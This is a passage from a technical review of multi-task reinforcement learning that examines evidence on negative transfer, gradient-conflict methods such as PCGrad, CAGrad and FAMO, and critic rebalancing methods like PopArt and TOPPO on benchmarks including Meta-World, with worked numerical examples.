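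In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the benchmark with a different arm and retuned the rewards. They count an attempt as successful if the object reaches the goal at any moment, while some other papers require it to be there at the end. After a billion frames of training, their plain joint PPO agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on ten tasks and 63.3% on 50. The original paper reported 30.5% for PPO on ten tasks. Too much changed between the two studies to tell what produced the improvement, but the original figure was clearly not a fixed limit on what one network can learn with joint PPO.

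### Atari agents and distillation

The belief that joint training does harm is older than Meta-World. Much of it comes from attempts to train one agent on many Atari games, which differ in appearance, controls and objectives. Yu, Quillen and colleagues write that many early multitask methods showed substantial negative transfer between games, and cite two 2015 papers, *Actor-Mimic* and *Policy Distillation*.

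As the second title suggests, one response was to train specialists first and then distill them into a single network. That network learns to reproduce the probabilities that each specialist gives to the possible actions. Since this stage uses no reward, games with large scores cannot dominate it. Distral, a method from 2017, trains the specialists and a shared policy together. According to *MTRL-CG* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it pulls each task's policy toward the shared one by penalizing the difference between them. The older two-stage method is still used. Joshi and colleagues mention recent work on robot parkour that trains a policy for each motor skill and then distills these policies into one.

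If the distilled network performs as well as its specialists, it evidently has enough capacity for all their skills. If joint training had earlier failed in a network of that size, the difficulty would then lie in learning the skills from reward at the same time. Distillation is weaker evidence about the network's structure, since a network that copies ten specialists might well end up as a collection of ten behaviors.

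*IMPALA* (2018), named after the agent it introduced, found positive transfer on one set of tasks and negative transfer on another, using the same algorithm. It compared joint agents with specialists on both sets. On 30 tasks in a three-dimensional simulated world, the joint agent averaged 46.5% of human performance and the specialists 44.5%, with each task's score capped at 100%. The joint agent did better on language tasks and laser tag, among others. On 57 Atari games, the joint agent averaged 176.9% of human performance and the specialists 957.6%. Both had 200 million frames per game, and only the joint agent had its training settings tuned automatically, so the comparison, if anything, favored it. However, the Atari scores were not capped, so a few games with very high scores could account for much of the gap.

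*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) then changed how the IMPALA agent learned from rewards of different sizes. PopArt gives each game its own value output and rescales it, so that games with scores in the thousands do not dominate training over games with scores in single digits. The joint agent reached a median of 110% of human performance on the 57 games, and the same agent without the rescaling did much worse. It also outperformed a set of 57 specialists that had processed as many frames in total, but those specialists used DQN, an older algorithm, so this comparison does not measure transfer. The gain from rescaling suggests that differences in score size had caused a good part of the harm from joint training.

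### The multi-task barrier

Grigsby and colleagues applied this idea to agents that must work out their task from experience. They distinguish tasks, such as different video games, from variants of a task, such as levels of one game. Agents can often adapt to many variants, but adding even a few quite different tasks may lead to what the researchers call the multi-task barrier, where the difficulty of optimizing for several tasks at once outweighs any benefit that learning one task has for the others.

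The paper traces part of this difficulty to the critic, which usually learns by minimizing its squared prediction error. Suppose the critic is wrong by 10% in two games, one with a true return of 1,000 and the other with a true return of 10. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so the first game determines nearly all of the update. Designing rewards with similar maximum values does not fully solve the problem, because an agent learns some tasks sooner than others and its returns still differ in size during training.

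Grigsby and colleagues therefore had the critic sort returns into a fixed set of bins on a compressed scale, which makes the loss depend on relative error. They also trained the actor to imitate past actions that the critic rated above the actor's current average, however large the difference. On 45 Meta-World tasks, their agent more than doubled the success rate of the original paper's comparable method at 100 million steps. It also improved results in eight of ten Atari games.

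Their most informative experiment used five games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. They multiplied the rewards in the easiest game by 100, divided those in another by 10, and retrained the agents. With the standard losses, the agent recovered most of its performance in the easiest game but failed to improve in the other four. The new losses made the agent far less sensitive to the change. Rescaling the rewards changed neither the games nor the best way to play them, so a conflict between goals cannot explain the failure to improve. They attribute "some, but not all" of the general difficulty to reward scale.

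The amount of negative transfer can also depend on the form of the input. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compared text and multimodal versions of the same environments and found that mixing the environments in training lowered performance by 1.3% in the text version and 10.7% in the multimodal version.

### Separate policies for conflicting tasks

Recent work also tries to determine which tasks should share a policy. Meng and colleagues first train one agent on all the tasks. At intervals, they take a trial step on task i alone and record how much the critic's value estimates for task j rise or fall. They average the effects of i on j and j on i for each pair, use these averages to cluster the tasks, and train a new policy for each cluster. The measure is indirect, since a higher value estimate does not guarantee better behavior.

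They tried this on MT10 with CARE, a multitask method that uses written task descriptions. The success rates below are percentages averaged over three runs. "Fixed" means objects and targets stay in place, and "varied" means each episode draws one of 50 arrangements.

| Policies for the ten tasks | Fixed, peak | Fixed, end | Varied, peak | Varied, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 77 | 77 | 74 | 69 |
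| Random groups | 83 | 80 | 72 | 47 |
| Three groups by measured affinity | 97 | 87 | 87 | 73 |
| Ten policies, one per task | 93 | 87 | 76 | 34 |

The first and last rows give the average transfer. With fixed positions it is −10 points at the end of training, which fits the first premise. With varied positions it is +35 points at the end, but −2 at the peak. The ten specialists evidently learned the varied tasks about as well as the shared policy did, then lost more than half of their success. Sharing may have made training more stable, or the training settings may have suited the specialists badly. Either way, the result counts as large positive transfer only if final scores are compared, because the difference at the peak is negligible.

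Zhang and colleagues instead estimate affinity by starting from a policy trained on all the tasks and using a linear approximation to predict how well it would do after further training on various random subsets. Two tasks get a high affinity if predicted performance tends to be high for subsets that contain both. Three groups formed this way, each with its own Soft Modularization policy, averaged 94.0% on MT10, against 82.0% for one such policy on all ten tasks. Two groups gave 89.5% and four gave 95.1%. Splitting the tasks into three random groups gave only 58.2%. This suggests that the random groups separated tasks that had been helping one another, since any split should have helped somewhat if sharing mostly did harm. Grouping tasks by the similarity of their gradients gave 69.6%, which is still worse than the single policy.

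Both studies support the view that some pairs of tasks are learned less well together. They also show that it can be best to train a few policies that each handle several tasks. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses several specialized policies to limit negative transfer. More policies usually mean more weights in total, though, so the measured gain from grouping is partly due to size unless the comparison includes other groupings with as many policies, such as the random groups.

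### When more tasks help

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) reports one of the clearest cases of positive transfer. A simulated humanoid was trained to stand, walk, run, climb stairs, crawl, slide, and get past poles and hurdles. Some agents learned one of these tasks, some learned four, and some learned all eight plus a maze. With the same total budget of environment steps, average performance across the eight tasks rose when agents trained on four tasks instead of one, and rose again when they trained on nine. Because the average always covers the same tasks, it avoids the problem with comparing MT10 and MT50.

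EZ-M learns a model of how the body moves and searches through predicted actions before choosing one. The physics is the same whatever the humanoid is trying to do, so every task supplies data for the same model. By the paper's estimate, an agent with a shared model needs about d + Kr samples to learn K tasks, where d is the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics and r is the number needed to learn one task's reward. An agent that shares nothing needs K(d + r). With invented values of 900,000 for d and 100,000 for r, nine tasks would take 1.8 million samples with sharing and 9 million without. The second formula describes a worst case, since agents without an explicit model can also share some of what they learn.

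EZ-M comes close to the goal-general optimizer defined earlier, except that its designers wrote the search procedure. It improves as tasks are added, as the third premise predicts for such an agent. But because the search procedure is fixed, the improvement must come from the learned parts that guide it, above all the world model. An agent with separate behaviors and a shared world model could benefit in the same way.

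Positive transfer also appears in simpler agents. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) used a small grid world with four tasks. When one network learned all four, training was slow under a schedule that put the hardest task first and neglected the easy ones, because practice on the easy tasks would have helped with the hard one. In other cases, whether transfer looks positive or negative depends on the summary statistic. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a single agent for 26 Atari games had a higher mean score than 26 specialists but a lower median, which can happen when a few games improve a lot and the typical game doesn't improve.

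### What the first premise can claim

The evidence supports the claim that, for some sets of tasks and training methods, a joint agent does worse on certain tasks than specialists with equal practice. This is narrower than the first premise, which was that joint training often makes a network worse at some tasks than training on each alone. "Often" is hard to justify from published results because many benchmark papers report only joint scores, and researchers who propose a remedy for interference have reason to test it where interference is severe.

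A negative Tᵢ is also weak evidence about an agent's structure until researchers have ruled out unrelated causes. In the Procgen experiment, rescaling the rewards of two games was enough to stop an agent from improving at four of the five games, though a change of units is unlikely to have turned a planner into a collection of habits.

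## Gradient conflict and the methods that remove it

The second premise is that when joint training harms performance, it does so because the tasks require conflicting changes to the weights they share. Researchers test this by measuring how far the tasks' gradients point in opposite directions. They have also devised training methods that remove this conflict between gradients, which should restore performance if the premise is right.

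### Why conflict alone is harmless

Let g₁ and g₂ be two tasks' gradients on the shared weights. The cosine of the angle φ between them is

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions.

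A slightly simpler version of the two-weight drawer network has gradients (4, 0) for opening and (−1, 1) for closing. Their dot product is −4 and their lengths are 4 and 1.41, so their cosine is −0.71. Their plain sum is (3, 1). Subtracting t times this sum from the weights, for small t, changes each task's loss by about −t times the dot product of the sum and that task's gradient. The loss on opening falls by about 12t and the loss on closing rises by about 2t, so the total falls by about 10t.

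This step runs directly against the gradient of the total, so no other small step of the same length would lower the total more. Training is supposed to minimize the total, and by that standard the conflict has done no harm. The network gets slightly worse at closing but improves more at opening. Yu and colleagues accept this point, though they blame conflict for much of the trouble with joint training.

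Both tasks can improve even when their gradients conflict. If the two gradients have the same length, a small step against their sum lowers each loss by t‖g‖²(1 + cos φ), which is positive unless the gradients are exactly opposed. In the example, the loss for closing rises because its gradient is much shorter than the one for opening.

### When conflict might hurt

Yu and colleagues therefore proposed that conflict does damage when the gradients also differ greatly in length, so that one task dominates the sum, and the loss has high positive curvature. They called these three conditions the "tragic triad".

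Curvature matters because a gradient gives only a straight-line estimate of how a step will change the loss. Where the loss curves upward, it ends up higher than estimated. The dominant task then improves less than expected, and the other task worsens more. A step that seemed likely to reduce the total loss may instead increase it, and the same error can recur at the next step. Yu and colleagues constructed a two-weight problem in which each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, stalls there at a point that meets all three conditions.

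### One step of gradient surgery

Their remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", the method of gradient surgery mentioned earlier. It calculates each task's gradient separately and checks the cosine for each pair. If the cosine is zero or positive, it leaves the gradients alone. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

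and likewise for g₂ with the roles reversed. In the drawer example, g₁ · g₂ is −4 and ‖g₂‖² is 2, so the new gradient for opening is (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2). This is at right angles to the original gradient for closing, so a small step against it leaves the loss on closing unchanged. The new gradient for closing is (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1), which is at right angles to the original gradient for opening.

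The sum of the new gradients is (2, 3). A small step against it lowers the loss on opening by 8t and the loss on closing by t. But the total loss falls by only 9t, compared with 10t for the plain step, even though the PCGrad step is slightly longer.

Curvature can reverse this. Suppose the total loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. For a step of size t in the direction (a, b), curvature adds ½t²(10a² + b²) to the loss predicted by a straight line. The plain step moves further along the first weight, so curvature adds more to its loss.

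| Step size | Change in total loss, plain step | Change in total loss, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.095 | −0.088 |
| 0.1 | −0.545 | −0.655 |

The plain step is better at the smaller size and PCGrad at the larger one, with the crossover at about 0.048.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad takes each task's gradient in turn, goes through the other tasks' gradients in random order, and removes any part that conflicts with theirs. It then adds up the results. In an actor-critic agent, it does this for both networks. All the weights remain shared, and the method adds no settings to tune.

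### What the theorem guarantees

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when one PCGrad step leaves the total loss at least as low as one plain step. It uses two quantities that depend only on the gradients:

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

ξ = (1 − cos² φ) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

Φ is 1 if the gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. ξ determines how much curvature the theorem needs. Let L be an upper limit on the curvature of the total loss in any direction, and let ℓ be a lower limit on its average curvature along the plain step. PCGrad does at least as well as the plain step if

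- cos φ ≤ −Φ, so the gradients conflict strongly, differ in length, or both;
- ℓ ≥ ξL, so the curvature along the plain step is high;
- t ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξL), so the step is large.

In the drawer example Φ is 0.63, so the first condition holds, because −0.71 is below −0.63. But ξ is 1.3, so the second condition cannot hold, because ℓ is never greater than L. PCGrad still did better at a step size of 0.1, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary. An appendix to the paper presents a version of them as necessary too, but the proof only compares bounds on the two losses, and the drawer example is a counterexample.

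The third condition requires a step size above 2/ℓ, which limits the guarantee to cases where a plain gradient step would overshoot so far that it raised the total loss. A separate theorem in the paper shows that PCGrad converges on two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but it assumes a step size of at most 1/L, so no step size satisfies both theorems. Even in the convex case, PCGrad may stop short of the minimum, at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and the projections reduce both to zero. Yu and colleagues expect the randomness of training to make this unlikely in practice.

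### The results of 2020

The main support for PCGrad came from experiments. Yu and colleagues combined it with SAC and trained a single policy on each of two Meta-World task sets. One policy learned all ten tasks in MT10, and another learned about 70% of the 50 tasks in MT50. With plain SAC, a single policy learned fewer than half the tasks in each set, and so did a policy with a separate output layer for each task. Agents trained separately on each task eventually matched PCGrad on both sets but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

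Yu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why PCGrad worked. PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the plain update, so they tested agents that used only one of these changes. Both did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse. They also tracked the triad through the first 100 iterations of training on two tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. While the agent had not yet begun to learn to press the button, conflicting gradients mostly met the theorem's first condition. Once the PCGrad agent began to succeed, they met it less often. This fits the hypothesis, but the gradients could equally have changed as a result of learning.

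PCGrad also helped with image recognition. The researchers divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into 20 classification tasks. One network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independent networks.

These results support the second premise, since removing conflict appeared to remove the harm. They are harder to reconcile with the fourth, which holds that successful remedies keep the tasks separate. PCGrad gives no task its own weights, yet agents trained with it needed less experience than specialists, so training on some tasks must have helped with others.

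In *Meta-World+*, McLean and colleagues could not reproduce PCGrad's published success rates on the Meta-World benchmark. They list those rates as 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but they obtained 70.5% and 45.8%. They suspect that the original work used an early version of the benchmark that is no longer available. PCGrad was still one of the two best of the five methods they compared on MT10, and they suggest that its way of handling gradient conflict may explain why it also did well on MT50.

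### CAGrad and FAMO

PCGrad can stop at any point where no step would improve every task at once, and which of these points it reaches depends partly on where training started. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed a method called CAGrad that stays closer to the original objective. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks for the update d that does most for whichever task would gain least:

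maximize the smallest gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c limits how far the update can depart from the average gradient. At c = 0, the method is plain gradient descent. For any c below 1, it provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero.

In the drawer example, the average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). With c = 0.5, CAGrad moves it to about (0.94, 1.06). A small step of size t against this new gradient lowers the loss on opening by 3.76t and the loss on closing, the weaker task, by only 0.12t. With c below about 0.45, CAGrad could not have kept the loss on closing from rising.

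Both methods need a separate gradient for every task, which can take a lot of computation with 50 tasks. A later method, FAMO, avoids this by adjusting the weight of each task's loss during training, so it never compares the directions of the tasks' gradients.

### A simple sum with ordinary regularization

The most direct challenge to gradient surgery concerns its baseline, unitary scalarization, which minimizes the simple sum of the tasks' losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier researchers had trained this baseline badly. Their paper, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compares it with PCGrad and several other specialized methods, using the same code for all of them.

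Three of their benchmarks involved images: recognizing two overlapping digits, labeling celebrity photographs with 40 attributes (CelebA), and identifying objects and distances in street scenes. For these, they let every method use standard regularization techniques, which stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely, such as penalizing large weights, switching off random units during training, and stopping training early. They chose the best version of each network on one set of images and tested it on another, whereas several earlier papers had reported results on the same images used for choosing.

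For Meta-World, Kurin and colleagues used SAC with a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large weights in the actor. They also stored raw rewards and normalized them only when drawing a batch for training. An earlier implementation had rescaled each reward by a moving average before storing it, so similar experiences could end up with very different rewards.

No specialized method consistently beat the simple sum on any of the four benchmarks. On MT50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. An MT50 run took about 15 hours with the simple sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower. Kurin and colleagues believe that the plain SAC agent did so badly in 2020 because its rewards were not normalized. If so, much of PCGrad's reported advantage came from differences in the size of rewards, which also held agents back in the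 Atari and Procgen experiments.

Their analysis of PCGrad supports the same conclusion. They prove that its update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the drawer example, the update (2, 3) equals 1.25 times the gradient for opening plus 3 times the gradient for closing, so PCGrad has the same effect as giving the neglected task more weight. If two conflicting gradients are equally long, PCGrad gives both tasks the weight 1 − cos φ, which makes the step longer but leaves its direction unchanged. For two tasks, then, PCGrad changes the direction of training only if the gradients conflict and differ in length. Kurin and colleagues speculate that PCGrad helped on MT50 by reducing differences in the scale of the tasks' returns.

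They also suggest that the specialized methods act as regularizers. With more than two tasks, PCGrad's random order adds noise, and the method can stop at more points than plain descent can. Both effects can limit overfitting. When they removed all the usual regularization from the CelebA experiment, the specialized methods began to overfit later than the simple sum, but stopping the simple sum early was enough to match them. Another method, GradDrop, randomly blocks parts of gradients whose signs disagree. Ignoring the signs when choosing which parts to block worked about equally well on CelebA, which is hard to explain if disagreement was the problem.

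The regularization account fits the image tasks better than the robot tasks. In the image experiments, most methods brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so the remaining difficulty was performance on new images. Meta-World agents, by contrast, are scored on the tasks they trained on, and many never learn some of them. Kurin and colleagues call regularization only a partial explanation. They also acknowledge that they had limited computation for tuning and that the simple sum may do worse in settings they did not try.

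### What weighted sums can miss

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) examined a more flexible baseline, in which the researcher chooses a fixed weight for each task's loss and trains on the weighted sum. A solution is Pareto optimal if no task can improve without another getting worse, and the Pareto front is the set of all such solutions. If every loss is convex, each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights, so no other method can do better than a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Neural network losses are not convex, and the paper left open whether weighted sums can still reach the whole front.

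*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives the most substantial defense of gradient methods. It studies a linear network in which k tasks share one hidden layer of width q and each has its own output. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time, so the Pareto front is a single point and minimizing any weighted sum of the losses leads to it. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the hidden layer. The achievable combinations of losses then form several intersecting surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie where they meet, at a point that minimizing a weighted sum cannot reach.

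For k tasks, the exact conditions under which weighted sums reach the whole front are known when the network has q = 1 or q = k − 1 hidden units. With one hidden unit, they reach it only if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. For tasks drawn at random, the probability that such a flip exists shrinks roughly exponentially in the square of the number of tasks.

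An experiment on three torque-prediction tasks from a robot dataset showed the same pattern. The researchers trained 100,000 one-unit networks, each on a randomly weighted sum of the task losses. Nearly all the solutions favored one or two tasks. Two versions of MGDA, an older method that looks for a direction in which every task improves, found balanced solutions that none of those networks had reached.

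Hu and colleagues' result concerns fixed weights, while PCGrad's weights change from step to step, so the result is consistent with Kurin and colleagues' account of PCGrad as a form of reweighting. Hu and colleagues did not test PCGrad in this experiment, so the result is not evidence for it. They do not endorse any particular method and doubt that any single one works everywhere. In their result, the trade-off also depends on the size of the network. They note that it disappears in nonlinear networks too if these are wide enough, though training may be unable to find a solution that serves every task even if one exists.

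### Does conflict predict the harm?

The studies discussed so far judged conflict by how well methods for removing it worked. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews examined conflict itself in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2025). They separated how well joint training minimizes a task's loss on the training examples from how well the network then performs on new ones, two effects that earlier work had tended to treat as one.

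They trained single-task and multitask networks on five collections of image and language tasks, with three runs each, and compared their accuracy on new examples at points where their training losses were equal. For tasks with large positive or negative transfer, a gap in accuracy appeared within a few epochs (passes through the training data), in some cases while the loss was still more than a million times its final value, and it usually persisted. The two kinds of network should have been equally accurate at these points if joint training did harm only by preventing the loss from falling far enough.

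Another experiment varied the amount of conflict. The researchers chose three of the CIFAR-100 tasks as targets and trained each alongside different random sets of other tasks. At every epoch they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient that the network followed, averaged over 200 batches. A lower cosine meant more conflict for the target.

Optimization was worse when tasks conflicted more. Conflict was associated with a sharper loss surface, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the loss more, and with two other measures that earlier work had linked to poor performance on new data. But it had almost no correlation with the target task's accuracy on new images. When the target task was telling kinds of fish apart, the set of companion tasks that conflicted with it most produced the best accuracy.

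PCGrad had a similarly uneven effect. On CIFAR-100 it significantly changed accuracy on only four tasks. In all four, whether accuracy rose or fell, the lowest training loss was higher than with the plain sum and the loss surface was less sharp.

For reinforcement learning, the finding about optimization may matter more than the one about accuracy. Researchers score robot agents on tasks the agents have practiced, so conflict that makes it harder to reduce the training loss could well lower their success. Yu and colleagues' hypothesis could therefore still hold in robot control, although these experiments tested no agents. The experiments do undermine any general rule that more conflict between tasks means more negative transfer. Zhang and colleagues' poor results from grouping Meta-World tasks by gradient similarity are also evidence against such a rule.

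### Newer comparisons

Joshi and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison on robot tasks, using their rebuilt version of Meta-World. They added each method to the joint PPO agent described earlier and did ten training runs for each. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | MT10, interval | MT50, average | MT50, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 87.0–88.0 | 63.3 | 60.9–65.4 |
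| PCGrad | 83.2–88.3 | 59.7 | 55.5–64.1 |
| CAGrad | 79.2–86.3 | 67.7 | 64.8–70.5 |
| FAMO | 82.5–91.6 | 74.5 | 73.3–75.8 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance. PCGrad does no better than the plain sum on MT10 or MT50, and CAGrad does worse on MT10 and somewhat better on MT50. Only FAMO gives a large improvement, on MT50, and it works by changing the weights of the losses. On the paper's parkour tasks for a four-legged robot, PCGrad got 80.6% of the way through the easy courses and the plain sum got 80.4%. On the hard courses, PCGrad got 56.0% of the way and the plain sum 54.5%.

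They also measured the cosines between the tasks' gradients in the actor and the critic separately, and found clear conflicts in the critic but not similar ones in the actor. Conflict in the critic can slow the actor's training, but it is poor evidence that the actor's responses to different goals are incompatible.

Some researchers have kept the projection but made it one-sided. *DGS-MLDG* (2026), a method for detecting faked speech, trains a network on some kinds of recording while checking that its updates also help with others. In its tests, PCGrad, CAGrad and a related method did not consistently beat the ordinary version of this training, apparently because they treat the two objectives as equals. Removing the conflicting part of only one objective's gradient gave the lowest error rates on two test sets. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict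 Resolution* (2025) adds priorities to PCGrad, so that it treats a robot's main objectives differently from the extra terms that regularize its movements. These methods may be useful, but they deal mainly with objectives of unequal importance, whereas opening and closing a drawer matter equally.

Defenders of gradient surgery can also question the benchmarks. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) calls several standard image benchmarks "weakly conflicting", including CelebA and the overlapping digits that Kurin and colleagues used. A method that removes conflict has little to remove on such benchmarks. But the paper's new method matched or beat the specialized gradient methods on them without their additional computation.

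### What is left of the second premise

Conflicting gradients do occur, and they can plausibly slow training when one task's gradient is much larger than another's and the loss is sharply curved. But in the experiments that improved performance most reliably, researchers changed the relative size of the tasks' rewards, returns or losses. Kurin and colleagues normalized rewards, for example, and FAMO adjusts the weights of the losses. These changes leave the goals the same and every network parameter shared. If the goals themselves placed incompatible requirements on the network, rebalancing the tasks should mostly have moved failure from some to others, but it raised average success on MT50 by 11 percentage points.

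The premise is defensible if it means that training on one task can hurt performance on others that share its weights, especially when the tasks' training signals differ in size or the network is too small to learn them all. But this could happen just as easily in a network learning a single planner as in one learning separate habits.

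## Value estimates, network size and task-specific modules

Besides gradient conflict, researchers have offered three explanations for why a jointly trained control agent fails at some of its tasks. The critic's value estimates may differ so much in scale across tasks that a few tasks dominate its training, in which case the remedy is to rebalance the critic. The network may be too small for all the tasks and need to be enlarged. Or the tasks may share too many weights, and the network may need to be divided into task-specific parts. Premise 4 of the reconstructed argument, that successful remedies keep the tasks apart, depends on the third explanation.

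### How easy tasks come to dominate the critic

In *TOPPO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace much of the trouble to the critic. They trained agents on Meta-World with PPO, using a separate actor and critic, each with three hidden layers of 400 units. For an agent learning the ten tasks of MT10, they measured the length of each task's gradient. The longest gradient was about 497 times as long as the shortest in the critic, but only about four times as long in the actor.

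This difference comes from how they train the two networks. The actor learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Li and colleagues rescale the advantages within each task to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a task with large rewards has no more influence on the actor than a task with small ones. But the critic normally learns to predict returns in their original units.

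The imbalance can reinforce itself. Suppose the agent soon learns to close the drawer but is still far from opening it. Returns for closing rise faster than the critic's predictions, and the errors produce large gradients. The critic's shared layers then develop features suited to predicting returns from closing. Because the critic uses the same features to estimate the value of opening, those estimates are biased. The actor then receives misleading advantages when it tries to open the drawer, reinforces the wrong movements and collects few useful attempts, which leaves the critic with even less useful data for its next update. Li and colleagues argue that changing the actor's gradients or the loss weights cannot break this cycle if the critic's gradients stay unbalanced.

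### Rebalancing the critic

Their method, TOPPO (short for "Tail-Optimized PPO"), adds four components to PPO. One is PopArt, the rescaling method that had earlier helped a single agent to learn 57 Atari games. For each task i, PopArt keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the values that the critic should predict. The critic learns to output a normalized value z, which the agent converts back to the original units:

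V = σᵢz + μᵢ

If returns typically vary by 100 in one task and by 1 in another, an error of 10 in the first and an error of 0.1 in the second both become 0.1 in normalized units. The two tasks then have a similar influence on the critic.

The mean and standard deviation change as the agent improves, which would shift the critic's value estimates even when it has learned nothing new. Suppose μ is 100 and σ is 50, and the critic outputs 0.4 for some state, which means a value of 120. If μ then rises to 110 and σ falls to 40, the same output would mean 126. PopArt prevents this by adjusting a small task-specific output step at the same time, so that the normalized output becomes 0.25 and the value stays at 120.

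A second component is layer normalization, which keeps the activity in each of the critic's hidden layers within a standard range. Li and colleagues added it because the critic's gradients for different tasks tended to line up along a few directions, which made it hard to change the value estimates for one task without changing those for others. Early in training on MT10, layer normalization reduced the average absolute cosine between two tasks' critic gradients from 0.34 to 0.20. This measure ignores sign, so it counts agreement between tasks as well as conflict.

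The third component, FairGrad, chooses a weight for each task's critic gradient. If two gradients at right angles have lengths of 10 and 1, their plain average points in nearly the same direction as the longer one. FairGrad divides each by its length, so both contribute equally. The last component is PCGrad, which TOPPO applies only to the actor.

The table shows success rates in percent on the 50 tasks of MT50, averaged over ten runs. Each row adds one component to the row above. The "ten worst" are the ten tasks with the lowest success in each run. The last column shows results from the same experiment with Meta-World's older reward functions.

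| Agent | All 50 tasks | Ten worst | All 50 tasks, older rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 78.5 | 6.6 | 45.2 |
| + layer normalization in the critic | 87.5 | 42.3 | 63.8 |
| + PopArt | 88.9 | 48.9 | 76.1 |
| + FairGrad in the critic | 90.1 | 52.4 | 78.8 |
| + PCGrad in the actor (TOPPO) | 90.9 | 56.5 | 79.7 |

With the newer rewards, layer normalization accounts for 9 of the 12 points that TOPPO gains over plain PPO. PopArt adds little, probably because the newer rewards already have similar scales across tasks. With the older rewards, whose scales differ widely, PopArt adds 12 points, or about 17 if FairGrad is already in use. Unequal reward scales are therefore only part of the critic's problem, and the rest seems to come from how its hidden layers represent the tasks.

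PCGrad, the only component aimed at conflict in the actor, adds less than a point to the average. It adds four points on the ten worst tasks, but scores vary by more than that between runs of the same agent.

Success on the two drawer tasks can depend heavily on the critic. On MT10, plain PPO closed the drawer on every attempt in all ten runs. It opened the drawer in only 20% of attempts on average, apparently because two runs learned the task and eight did not. Adding layer normalization to the critic raised success at opening to 99% and left closing at 100%. The rewards and the actor's design did not change, so the tasks' opposite goals had not made them incompatible for one network.

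ARS, a method that adapts the size of each task's rewards during training, provides further evidence about scale. In results that Li and colleagues quote, it raised SAC's average on MT50 from 47.6% to 65.9% with a network of the same size.

Li and colleagues trained no single-task specialists, so their results do not measure transfer. Some of the remaining failures may be on tasks that are hard to learn even alone. Success at object assembly, for example, was zero or almost zero with every combination of components in the table. TOPPO did worse than plain PPO on one task, push-back, where success fell from 30% to 10%.

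### Training without a critic

If a poor critic causes much of the harm, an agent without one should do better. Joshi and colleagues tested this on their rebuilt version of Meta-World, part of the MTBench benchmark. They had found clear gradient conflict only in the critic, so they trained their PPO agent without one. Instead, they waited until the end of each episode and used the return the agent had actually received. The resulting method is close to GRPO, an algorithm other researchers had introduced for language models.

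Without a critic, average success rose from 87.5% to 91.1% on ten tasks and from 63.3% to 74.5% on 50 tasks (MT50), although the actor still shared its weights among all the tasks. The improvement on MT50 was about as large as the one from FAMO, the best gradient method that Joshi and colleagues tried.

Removing the critic also removes errors that have nothing to do with other tasks. An inaccurate critic can mislead an agent with only one task, and the experiment did not measure how much removing the critic would help such an agent. However, the larger improvement on 50 tasks suggests that the critic becomes a greater problem as the number of tasks grows. Actual returns also vary a lot from one episode to the next, so the method needs large batches of experience. Joshi and colleagues could collect these because they ran thousands of simulations in parallel.

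### Four ways to divide a network

Designers who suspect that tasks share too many weights can give each task some of its own. In the simplest design, each task has its own output layer, or head, and shares the rest of the network. For example, one head turns the final hidden layer's activity into movements for opening a drawer, and another turns it into movements for closing one. The heads are a small part of the network. Li and colleagues count about 1.8 million parameters in one standard SAC agent for ten tasks and 2.0 million for 50. Each extra task therefore adds about 7,000 parameters, including those for its entry in the task input.

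Soft Modularization divides every hidden layer into several modules, all of which can be used for every task. A second network takes the state and the task input and sets how strongly each module feeds into each module of the next layer. Opening and closing a drawer might both use a module that guides the hand to the handle, then use later modules in different proportions.

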